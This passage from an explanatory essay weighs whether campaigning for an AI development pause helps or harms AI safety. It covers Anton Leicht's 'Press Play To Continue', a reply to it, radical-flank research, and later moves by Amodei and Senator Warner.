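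But the letter doesn't seem to have persuaded the other three. Amodei says he changed his mind because of the recent incidents and early signs of self-improving AI. The incidents would probably have alarmed him even without the letter.

The letter's most likely contribution was to make the idea familiar. When the incidents came, reporters could compare Amodei's proposal with one that readers already knew, and campaigners had organisations ready for new volunteers. The worst fear about failed calls looks wrong in this case, because industry leaders still called for a slowdown three years later, whatever credibility the signers had lost. It is impossible to tell whether the letter made that more or less likely. Nobody could detect a harmful effect of two or three percentage points, which was enough to make a hopeless campaign a bad idea in the example above.

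### Whether asking for a pause is bad politics

Anton Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that campaigning for a pause damages AI safety even if the danger is real. He wrote it in March 2026, just after Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building data centers. He thinks the call for a pause will probably fail, that failure will make later safety laws harder to pass, and that success would be harmful in itself.

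He expects the proposal to fail because it appeals to the left of one party and the populist right of the other, and proposals with that kind of support rarely get 60 votes in the Senate. He expects lasting damage because condemning a pause gives moderates an easy way to show they aren't against technology. Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the bill within hours of its introduction, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". He expects harm even if the proposal succeeds, because politicians in a hurry would pass the popular domestic part and leave the international treaty for later, making the pause unilateral.

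Campaigners often answer that radical demands make moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht replies that this only works if there is a moderate group with the same aims, and that none existed. An experiment in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) supports part of his case. It gave 2,772 people descriptions of animal rights and climate groups. A radical group's tactics, such as damaging property, raised support for a moderate group, but its more radical aims did not.

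*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply from April 2026, objects that Leicht assumes politics will stay much as it is, even though AI is very quickly becoming a more important issue. It also doubts that campaigners could be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its details. Leicht answered that campaigners might have just enough power to damage their own position, because the details they need, especially the treaty, are the hardest to win.

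Events since then support the reply more than Leicht on one point, because a moderate group now exists. Warner was trying to pass an AI safety bill of his own by September, and Amodei was asking for a slowdown while insisting that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Either could be using the radical demand to look reasonable, though the July incidents explain their behaviour at least as well. Leicht has been right about votes so far, since no pause bill has got out of committee. His warning about a hasty unilateral law also remains sound, because an early pause of that kind is worth having only if it makes a later one much more likely.

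Leicht would rather start with transparency rules, then build up independent auditing, and then fix whatever problems the auditors find. *Contra Leicht* argues that if the auditors find a model too dangerous to continue with, someone will need the power to stop the work, so even Leicht's cautious plan may eventually depend on having the means to impose a pause.
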